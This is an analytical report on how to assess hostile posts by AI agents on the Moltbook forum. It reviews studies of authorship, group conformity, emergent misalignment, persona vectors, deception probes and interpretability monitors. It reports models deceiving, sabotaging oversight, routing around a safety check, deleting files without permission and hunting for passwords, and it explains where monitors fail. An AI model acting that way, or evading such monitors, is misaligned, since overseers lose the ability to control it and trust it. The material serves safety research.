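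Li acknowledges having no posts of known authorship to check the method against, and warns that errors may remain because the work took under three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools. The broad conclusion could still be right, but an assessor can't use the study to determine whether a person was behind any particular hostile post, or what share of such posts people wrote.

Other estimates differ widely. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, judged 87.3% of 134 sampled posts to be AI-written and 6%, or eight posts, to be human. PropensityLabs had judged about two-thirds of the 1,000 most upvoted posts to be human. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that 15–20% of agents had some human steering.

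The studies used different samples and measured different things. A detector checks for signs of who composed the text, so it would classify a manifesto that an operator ordered from a model as AI-written. Timing is meant to indicate who triggered the post. Neither method can recover the operator's instructions. An assessor needs the agent's logs for that, because they show what activated the agent and what was in its context.

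### Replies to human-started threads

If people did start many of the hostile threads, it matters whether their influence lasted once agents took over. Li looked at 267 threads in which at least one reply had received a reply. In threads started by human-influenced agents, opening posts averaged 119 words, direct replies 65, and replies to those 16. In threads started by autonomous agents, the averages were 67, 68 and 38 words. Li fitted decay curves to these figures and reported half-lives of 0.58 and 0.72 steps down the thread, respectively. He interpreted this as agents quickly forgetting how a conversation began.

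Length is a poor measure of influence, since an agent can endorse a call for extinction in five words or write a long reply that ignores it. The curve also fits the second group badly, because direct replies there were as long as the opening posts. The two versions of the study differ on which threads drew more comments. In the first version, autonomous agents' threads drew 24.8 comments and human-influenced agents' threads drew 21.8. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 24.3.

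The evidence that the conversations were shallow is stronger. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and Zhang and colleagues found no thread deeper than four levels in their data. Most hostile posts were therefore unlikely to start a long exchange between agents, whoever wrote them.

### How many posts were hostile

Zhang and colleagues ran a keyword search on 137,485 posts from the forum's first nine days. They found 646 anti-human posts and 13,644 pro-human ones, a ratio of about 1 to 21, and described the anti-human posts as marginal and often satirical. *Form Without Function* covers a longer period and sorts almost 2.5 million posts and comments by how harmful they are, so its counts are much larger.

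| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Anti-human keywords, before the outage | 0.43% of posts |
| Li | Anti-human keywords, after the restart | 0.06% of posts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Anti-human keywords | 0.47% of posts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pro-human keywords | 9.92% of posts |
| *Form Without Function* | Toxic: insults, harassment and hate speech | 3.1% of posts and comments |
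| *Form Without Function* | Manipulative, including anti-human rhetoric | 17.3% of posts and comments |
| *Form Without Function* | Malicious: scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse | 7.2% of posts and comments |

Keyword counts can be too low or too high. They miss threats that avoid the listed words or are in a language the list doesn't cover, and they include posts that quote a manifesto to mock it. The pro-human count may also be inflated, since Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to write about helping their humans.

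More importantly, anti-human language is only part of what worried people. One of the forum's highest-scoring posts, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", urged agents to question and break their safety guidelines. Zhang and colleagues present it as social engineering (an attempt to manipulate its readers) rather than anti-human rhetoric. They also put 12.9% of posts in a broad category for consciousness and agency, which would cover both demands for autonomy and harmless essays on whether machines can think. The 0.47% figure is therefore a rough count of open contempt for humans, and demands for independence were probably more common.

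*Form Without Function* labelled 17.3% of items "manipulative", but this figure can't show how many were hostile. The label combines anti-human rhetoric with flattery, appeals to fear, exclusionary language and demands for obedience, and the study doesn't separate them. Two people labelled 44,376 posts, and software then gave every other item the label of the group it most resembled. An essay criticising a manifesto could easily get the same label as the manifesto because the two share much of their vocabulary. This may partly explain why the share labelled manipulative was as high as 38% among posts about identity.

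*Form Without Function* notes that Riegler and Gautam (2026) reported widespread anti-human sentiment in 19,802 early Moltbook posts and gave the forum a "critical" risk rating. Zhang and colleagues used an archive compiled by the same two researchers but called such content marginal. Hostility may have been more common in the earlier sample, but the findings also depend heavily on how hostility is defined.

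### A few accounts behind much of the harm

In *Form Without Function*, ten accounts out of 30,528 produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative and malicious items. The most prolific account wrote 22,447 of these items, mostly near-copies of one another. Five of the other nine are similar enough that they may be copies of a single set-up. Each had 11,000 to 13,400 upvotes and a similar degree of repetition, and 63% to 65% of its output was harmful. Together, these five produced about 11% of all harmful items.

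Political propaganda was similarly concentrated. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) found that 4% of the agents that posted propaganda wrote 51% of the propaganda posts.

The most prominent calls for autonomy may have had even fewer people behind them. Zhang and colleagues list the forum's four top-scoring posts as "NUCLEAR WAR", "Awakening to Autonomy", "Awakening Code" and one whose Chinese title means "Path to Autonomy". The last three came from the accounts SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li had identified these three and a fourth account as a comment farm that produced 32% of the comments in the first version's data, almost all on 5 February. When two of the four accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, but a later comparison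 found that their comments varied enough that the accounts could have had several operators.

As with Shellraiser's votes, the scores don't show how many agents agreed with a post. Zhang and colleagues recorded more than 700,000 points for each of the top three posts, but only 27,269 agents. They recorded a score of 190 and 2,966 comments for the "Total Purge" manifesto, which news reports said had tens of thousands of upvotes. Across all the posts they classed as attacks, 17% of replies discussed the idea as philosophy, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 4.9% went along with it.

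The totals therefore largely reflect how a few accounts behaved, and perhaps what even fewer operators told them to do. Counting agents instead of posts would help, but only if an assessor could also tell which agents shared an owner.

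## How group conversation changes what models say

Even when a model wrote a hostile post without human help, it had usually just read a page of other agents' posts, so the hostility may have come from those posts rather than the model. To infer one member's disposition from a group's talk, an assessor needs to know how conversation affects what models write. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the effect is substantial but not always in the same direction.

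### How replies build on one another

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) treats a discussion among agents as a closed loop, since each message feeds into later ones. It notes that toxic language can also spread through the summaries agents save to memory.

Context can change a model's tone a great deal. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) tested models that were told to imitate social media users. Without examples of a user's writing, the models produced few toxic replies. When the prompt included the user's real comments, even models that don't normally write toxic replies produced them.

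A simple formula shows how this can build up over a thread:

hostility of a reply = the model's own tendency + carry-over × hostility of the post it answers.

Suppose a model scores 1 on some scale of hostility when it writes alone, and each of its replies adds 0.9 times the score of the post it answers. If copies of it answer one another, their posts score 1, then 1.9, then 2.7, and level off at 10. A second model that scores 5 alone and adds 0.5 times the previous score also levels off at 10. Late in a long thread, the two models look equally hostile, though the second is five times as hostile alone. Real conversations are less regular, and Moltbook's threads rarely went more than a few levels deep. At the fourth level, the first model would score only 3.4 and the second 9.4.

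### Agreement with other agents

The carry-over is large partly because models tend to agree with what they read. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) measured this in six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading answers from invented participants, who all preferred a word the model had chosen less often. If the model sometimes chose that word when alone, a single participant raised the word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Most of the increase came from the first five participants. With ten, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

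When the participants chose a word with a quite different meaning, the models almost never followed. This is mildly reassuring, because a call for human extinction is very different from anything an assistant would normally write. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone could move a model through a series of small, plausible steps. A lobster persona and a thread of complaints about owners might supply some of those steps, although nobody has shown that models behave the same way when filling gaps as when writing forum posts.

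How readily a model conforms also depends on who its peers are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. With unlabelled peers, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 17.4% when the prompt described the model and its peers as AI assistants, and fell to 4.2% when it put the peers in an arbitrary rival group. On a forum reserved for AIs, every other member belongs to the model's own group. Soffer and colleagues note that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face called themselves "the swarm". However, the shared identity added only about four percentage points, and asking the models to reason first cut the rate with unlabelled peers to 6.7% and removed most of the differences between groups.

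*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that language models in group discussions followed their peers more closely than human participants did. The models' initial private answers still had some influence.

### Shared biases and votes

Agents that share a model also share its biases, but a group's choices don't always match those biases. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), using a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. The agents remember only their recent rounds, and the game ends when everyone uses the same word or after 1,000 rounds of the whole group. They simulated groups of various sizes, including 24, using choice probabilities taken from four models.

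Some groups amplified a preference that the model already had. Others developed a preference where the model had been neutral, or settled on the word that it had liked less. Llama 3.1, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay" on its own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" when alone, yet two models' groups settled on "her" and the other two models' groups settled on "his". When a group reverses a preference, discounting its talk won't recover a member's disposition, because the group favors the word that the member liked less.

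Votes also distort what agents read. Suppose one post in 100 is hostile, but it is striking enough to be voted into the top ten. An agent that reads those ten posts then sees 10% hostile material, although no agent has become more hostile. Moltbook's votes were concentrated enough for this to happen. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts, on a scale where 0 means everyone has an equal share and values near 1 mean one member has almost everything.

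That doesn't prove votes favoured drama. Price and colleagues found that early accounts accumulated far more votes, and some owners manufactured votes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classified the forum's writing as mostly neutral in tone, so if votes were pushing agents towards extremes, the effect was still small in the first week.

### Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

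The best-controlled study of opinions in a group is *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026). Each group had 25 agents running on one of three small open models, and discussed four contested topics for ten rounds. The researchers gave the agents starting positions balanced between the two sides, then had a separate model score the position in each reply. They also reran every group as 25 isolated agents, each seeing only its own earlier writing.

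The isolated agents lost an average of 44% of the variance in their positions. They had no one to agree with, so this loss came from the model drifting away from the positions it had been given. The groups ended with even less variance than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 of the 108, every agent that still held a position was on the same side. An agent's last message was therefore not a reliable sign of its starting position. Three sets of instructions meant to preserve disagreement mostly delayed its loss by about one round.

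Another experiment found no such shift to one side. In "group polarization", discussion pushes people further in the direction they already favoured. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), groups of agents rated an issue and then discussed it until they agreed on a position. Across 24 configurations, that position differed from the members' initial average by only −0.09 scale points. Groups that started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 moved 0.58 points towards the centre.

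The two results are compatible. Fadel and colleagues' groups began evenly split, so they had no majority view to exaggerate, and they may have settled on the side their model favoured. Agents can converge without radicalising one another. PropensityLabs likewise found no sign that power-seeking posts on Moltbook made other agents write more such posts.

Some models also shift towards their conversation partners more than others. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against copies of themselves and other models. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's last message moved from where it ended up when talking to its own copy (0) towards where its partner ended up when talking to its own copy (1). Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Models talking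 to their own copies settled into recognisable styles, but their stated positions did not steadily become more extreme.

Style may spread more easily than opinion. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi and colleagues (2026) placed a few persistently biased agents in a neutral population. The agents' rhetoric became very similar even where their measured opinions shifted only moderately. A thread in which every agent sounds like a revolutionary may therefore contain few that would argue for revolution if asked directly.

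### Escalation in conflict games

Experiments on escalation usually put models in a game where attacking is an option. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents choose in each period between "attack" and "do nothing", and one attack ends the game. Under one set of rules, 65% of games ended in conflict. When the number of periods was finite, every game did, as standard game theory predicts. Letting the agents communicate made simultaneous first strikes less common, so talk between agents can reduce conflict as well as increase it.

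*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises between leading models. No model chose a concession, even a symbolic one, when it was losing. The models readily threatened to use nuclear weapons but used them much less often. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight recent models in a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more often when the prompt emphasised coercion, though by different amounts.

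These games show that a hostile setting can make most models more aggressive, but the setting also makes it clear that they are in a contest. A model that plays a nuclear power badly has not turned against its users. The results also depend on which model is used. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) simulated 25 agents over three days with a Mistral model chosen partly because it would express hatred, so its results can't show how often a more restrained model would do so.

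### The spiritual bliss pattern

The clearest example of models drifting in conversation is a friendly one, which Anthropic described in May 2025 in the system card (testing report) for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, emoji or messages that represented silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript in 200 such conversations.

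Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and called the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to settle into. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish for *Claude Finds God*, described it as a kind of feedback loop. Ko and Geiping cite Scott Alexander's explanation, which fits the formula above, that each instance returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth. Length also mattered, because instances that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage.

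The pattern also appeared in automated safety tests, some of which gave Claude a harmful task. About 13% of these interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one interaction, the model began by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with short phrases from Zen Buddhism.

The direction of drift depends on the model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models each hold 60-message conversations with copies of themselves. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite settled into talk of spiritual bliss. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly did not, so even two models from the same company differed. Few people would conclude from the bliss transcripts that Claude has a hidden plan to convert its users, and the same caution applies to inferring a hidden plan from a hostile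 thread.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then gave the models harmful scientific requests, with the finished conversation still in context. Every model that had room to improve gave a larger share of safe responses than it had without the conversation, though GPT-4.1 nano barely changed. The spiritual content may have contributed little, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. Grok became safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind, including about six times as many harmless ones.

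### Well-behaved models in a worse-behaved group

Working together had the opposite effect in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers. They gave 12 business tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Ten were consulting projects based on real enforcement actions against companies. One of these was to raise a regional bank's profits without discriminating between borrowers. The other two tasks were software projects for a news recommender, which could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital system, which could save money by missing cases of sepsis. Consulting teams had 3 to 16 agents, which exchanged emails over multiple turns.

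With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Consulting teams scored 0.48 lower than single agents on a 0-to-1 ethics scale based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about 22% of the gap. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' work as less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

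The transcripts contain a mundane explanation. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, agents approved one another's work without checking it properly. The result could be harmful without any agent expressing hostility, so an assessor who searched the emails for contempt could miss the problem.

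The gap varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank to 0.05 in consulting and 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. All the models date from 2025. The study still shows that an agent that does well alone may not do well in a team.

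### Whether to assess the agent or the group

These experiments support two opposing inferences about hostile group talk. The first is that conversation exaggerates small tendencies, so an assessor should assume the talk overstates the risk. This is reasonable for predicting how the model would behave when working alone in somebody's inbox. But it assumes that groups always exaggerate. In Flint and colleagues' experiments, groups sometimes reversed a preference, and in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' experiments, conversation made models safer. Assessors therefore have to measure how much to correct for the effect of conversation, and in which direction.

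The second inference is that the group's behaviour is what matters, whatever its members would do alone, because companies increasingly use agents in teams. Shen and colleagues' results support this, but they don't make Moltbook a good test, because a team with a project, a manager and shared files is very different from a forum of strangers. An assessor should test the kind of group that people will use.

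The disagreement is partly about what counts as a disposition. A model that joins in whenever other agents are hostile has a stable tendency, even though it is never hostile on its own. How much that tendency matters depends on which agents the model will interact with.

An experiment can separate the possibilities by running the same model alone, with neutral partners and with hostile partners. The instructions, topic and number of turns should stay the same, and the solo version should continue from its own earlier messages, as in Fadel and colleagues' study. Otherwise the effect of a long conversation could be mistaken for the influence of other agents. The partners' messages should be scripted at first, because a live partner would also react to the model being tested. A second round with live partners would show how much those reactions add to the effect.

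Existing studies use parts of this design. *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025) compared debates between two neutral agents with debates in which one agent was told to be toxic. In the follow-up, *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), a heavily toxic partner raised the average number of arguments needed for agreement from 7.7 to 13.4 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. That measures delay, not whether the neutral agent became hostile. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) comes closer because it assesses models' traits before and after three-player games with default, benevolent or malicious participants.

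The table gives invented results for three models, as the share of each model's messages that are hostile.

| Model | Alone | With neutral partners | With hostile partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| B | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| C | 1% | 15% | 30% |

Consider three models: A is hostile in any setting, B mostly copies hostile partners, and C becomes hostile around almost any other agent. They would look much alike on a forum full of hostile posts, but would differ in teams where one conversation in 20 includes a hostile partner. B's rate of hostility is 1% with other partners and 30% with hostile ones, so its overall rate in these teams would be about 2.5% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%), compared with about 20% for A and 16% for C. Judging B by the forum would overstate its risk twelvefold, while testing C without other agents would miss nearly all of its risk.

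## What a model's internal activity shows about role-played hostility

The same hostile post could come from a model whose operator asked for a villain or from one whose training left it hostile. The model's internal activity might show which, even though the post doesn't. Researchers can measure when a model has left its usual helpful character, and they have found patterns of activity that make a model malicious when strengthened. But they can't yet tell from these patterns alone whether a model is only playing a part, because a requested part and a real tendency seem to involve the same ones.

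### How researchers find an activation direction

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, or activations. An activation direction is a pattern in them that tracks a trait or concept. To find one for hostility, researchers run the model on hostile texts and on friendly ones, average the activity for each group, and subtract:

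direction = average activity on hostile texts − average activity on friendly texts.

They scale the direction to a length of 1 and call it *v*. To measure new activity *h*, they project it onto *v*, which means multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results:

reading = *h* · *v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + …

Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (1, 1) on friendly texts and (4, 5) on hostile ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The friendly average has a reading of 1.4 and the hostile average 6.4. If a new post produces the activity (4, 3), its reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, which is closer to the hostile average.

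Researchers can also add or subtract a multiple of *v* from the activity while the model is writing, which they call steering. A reading alone shows only that a pattern accompanies hostile text. If adding the pattern makes the model more hostile and subtracting it makes the model less hostile, the pattern is part of the cause.

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, applied this method to character traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts. They called the resulting directions persona vectors and used them to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, from which software can produce the contrasting examples (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

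Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, says that its persona vectors come from models prompted to act with different personalities. A hostility vector made this way is based on requested role-play. A high reading on it shows that a model's activity resembles that of a model acting hostile, but someone judging hostile talk cannot tell from the reading whether the new case is also an act.

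### Drift from the default character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model has moved from its default character, whatever it has moved towards. The researchers had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including a reviewer, a ghost and a hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity when it fully played a role from its average activity when it answered as itself, and called the result the Assistant Axis. A high reading means the model's activity resembles its normal helpful character.

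One experiment tested what moves a model along the axis. Other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic. The tested models stayed near their default when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to break their safety training. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience had a particularly strong effect. Many Moltbook posts were about these subjects, so an assessor should expect low readings on the axis from agents writing such posts, even agents with no hostile aims. But the experiment did not include agents talking to one another, and none of the three models tested was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

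Lu and colleagues also tested whether drift makes harmful answers more likely. They created 2,750 opening exchanges that each combined a role with an unrelated question, then followed each exchange with 440 harmful requests, such as a request for ransomware strategies. Models gave harmful answers more often the further the opening moved them from their default, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Drift therefore accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Much of the rest presumably depended on the role. Models playing a demon, for example, gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the default.

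A low reading therefore shows that an agent has left its usual character, but not which character it has taken on. A high reading is more informative, because models near the Assistant end of the scale very rarely gave harmful answers.

The researchers also showed that the axis affects behaviour. They set a minimum reading, τ, and raised the activity whenever it fell below that level:

new activity = *h* + max(τ − *h* · *v*, 0) × *v*.

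The formula adds *v* only when the reading is below the minimum. For example, if the minimum is 5 and the reading is 2, it adds 3 units. Applying the formula reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model hostile even when nobody gives it a hostile role. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for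 quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were to rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

These answers sound like a cartoon villain's, though the user had not asked for a villain and the training examples contained only bad advice about cars. The model was playing a role, and because it did so across unrelated questions, playing that role had also become a disposition. After Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes named the role, mentioning a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

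To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many components, or features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can measure and steer without choosing a concept in advance. Out of 2.1 million features, the team picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad fine-tuning. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

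"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes several features of GPT-4o's internal activity that affect misalignment, the strongest of which it calls the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed them. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined. Its activity on a single test question could be enough to distinguish those models from well-behaved ones, and it sometimes revealed misalignment before the researchers' tests of behaviour did.

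A low reading on this feature would be less reassuring. Wang and colleagues counted an intention to harm or control people as misalignment, but not a wish for more power, so their results are more relevant to the "Total Purge" manifesto than to demands for autonomy. They also found that training a model to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks made it more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, without making it broadly misaligned. Monitoring only for a hostile persona might miss such a model.

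A disposition of this kind can also be easy to remove. Fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code. An assessor who finds a hostile disposition therefore can't assume that it will persist after the next round of training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to the text models learn from. In four open-weight models, bad fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm, and personas used to get around safety training, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with individual features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains,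 domination and harmful agency.

A model can therefore learn a villainous character from stories, as the role-play view holds, but fine-tuning on data as mundane as insecure code can then make that character part of how the model normally behaves.

### Deception probes and fiction

A deception probe flags internal activity that resembles a model's activity when it lies. Researchers can build one by comparing the model's activity on honest and dishonest statements, then setting a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A probe could help monitor conversations among agents because a model might plot without writing anything suspicious. To be useful on a forum, though, it would have to distinguish strategic lying, in which a model misleads somebody to get something, from acted lying, in which it writes a lie for a character. If the dishonest examples are lies that researchers told the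 model to tell, the probe has been trained on acted lying, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to ignore acted lies on the forum.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training. It used features for concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and flagged any transcript where a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A system based on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Staff reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups by hand.

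The need for this filter shows that the features respond to fiction as well as real conduct. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags it discarded as fiction. By design, each feature should flag about 1% of transcripts similar to the reference set, even if all are innocent. The share could be far higher on a forum where agents constantly write about conspiracies.

In an invented example, a forum has 10,000 messages, of which 10 are strategic lies, 1,000 are role-play and the rest are ordinary. A probe flags nine of the ten strategic lies, but also half of the role-play and 1% of the ordinary messages. That makes about 600 flagged messages, of which only 1.5% are strategic lies. An assessor who knew only the false-alarm rate for ordinary messages, and applied it to the role-play too, would expect about 109 flagged messages, of which 8% were strategic lies. The assessor would therefore overestimate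 the chance that a flagged message was a strategic lie by a factor of more than five.

Even outside fiction, an active secrecy feature does not establish an intention to deceive. In one coding session, a safety check stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy became active as it wrote the plan, though the text mentioned neither. But a second tool, which translates the model's activity into words, described the plan as a legitimate way to do the job. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not whether the model treated this as wrong.

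One remedy would be to measure whether the model is treating the situation as fiction. Anthropic has found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seem to track this. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a writer who builds such probes, describes how some came from contrasting sentences as simple as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Sonnet 4.5 had taken no misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and had said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When researchers steered it away from these directions, it voiced such suspicions less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

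In these tests, the model behaved better when it treated the scenario as unreal. Anthropic thought this was mostly because recognising a test reminded the model of its principles. On a forum, the model could instead behave worse if it took its situation for a story and continued it as the villain. So a high "fictional" reading while an agent wrote a manifesto would help explain the words, but it would not show that the agent was safe.

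### Telling a role from a disposition

A single reading of a model's internal activity while it writes a hostile post probably can't show whether someone requested the hostile persona. Researchers make persona vectors from examples of a model acting out a trait, and the features behind emergent misalignment appear to come from stories, so requested and unprompted hostility may produce the same activity. An assessor could learn more by changing the circumstances and checking whether the reading changes too.

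A requested role should fade once the request no longer applies. The models in the Assistant Axis study mostly behaved this way, with the content of the user's latest message accounting for 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its reading on the axis dropped, and it consistently gave unethical help. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the reading returned to the normal range. But when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs, so a normal reading does not prove that a role has stopped affecting a model's behaviour.

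A disposition should also appear when nobody has asked the model to play a role. The toxic persona feature met this test in the models trained on bad advice, because it was active on questions unrelated to their training. To test a forum agent this way, an assessor would remove its personality file and the other agents' posts, give it ordinary work and compare its internal activity with that of an earlier version of the model.

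The most important check is whether the pattern affects what the agent does. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them off just before the destructive act. It then had the model continue each session many times while steering its internal activity with persona vectors. Steering toward a cautious, analytical or perfectionist persona made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often.

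Steering the model towards peaceful or relaxed states increased destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia reduced them, apparently because the model stopped to think. In another session, the model was searching a computer's memory for passwords it had not been given. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made it refuse to continue. Anthropic thinks that such features represent both a forbidden act and a sense that it is bad, so a mild increase can encourage the act and a strong one can prevent it. These tests involved coding, not hostile talk, but they show why an assessor can't assume that an angry or sinister pattern leads to harmful action.

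The checks work best together. On the scale of the earlier toy example, suppose two models have readings of about 6 while playing a hostile agent on request. During ordinary work afterwards, the first model's reading falls to 1.4, the friendly average, but the second's falls only to 4.8. The second model also turns off its owner's log in 12% of trials, and subtracting the hostile direction reduces this to 2%. The first model was probably playing a part, while the second has a hostile disposition that affects its actions. A model trained to turn hostile only on a particular cue could still pass these checks unless the assessor includes the cue.

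### How reliable the tools are, and who can use them

The tool that described Mythos Preview's permissions plan as legitimate comes closest to reading directly what a model is doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic trains it. One copy of a model turns internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. Applied to an agent writing a manifesto, it might produce a description such as "playing a villain for an audience". But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and Anthropic warns that they can include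 invented details.

According to Anthropic's assessment as of 3 December (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. The interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but thinks they are becoming more necessary because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

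Other organisations are similarly cautious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits "poorly understood". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes in the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, and a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent in later layers. An alarm from a probe is a reason to look at the agent's logs, and developers can weigh it with other evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

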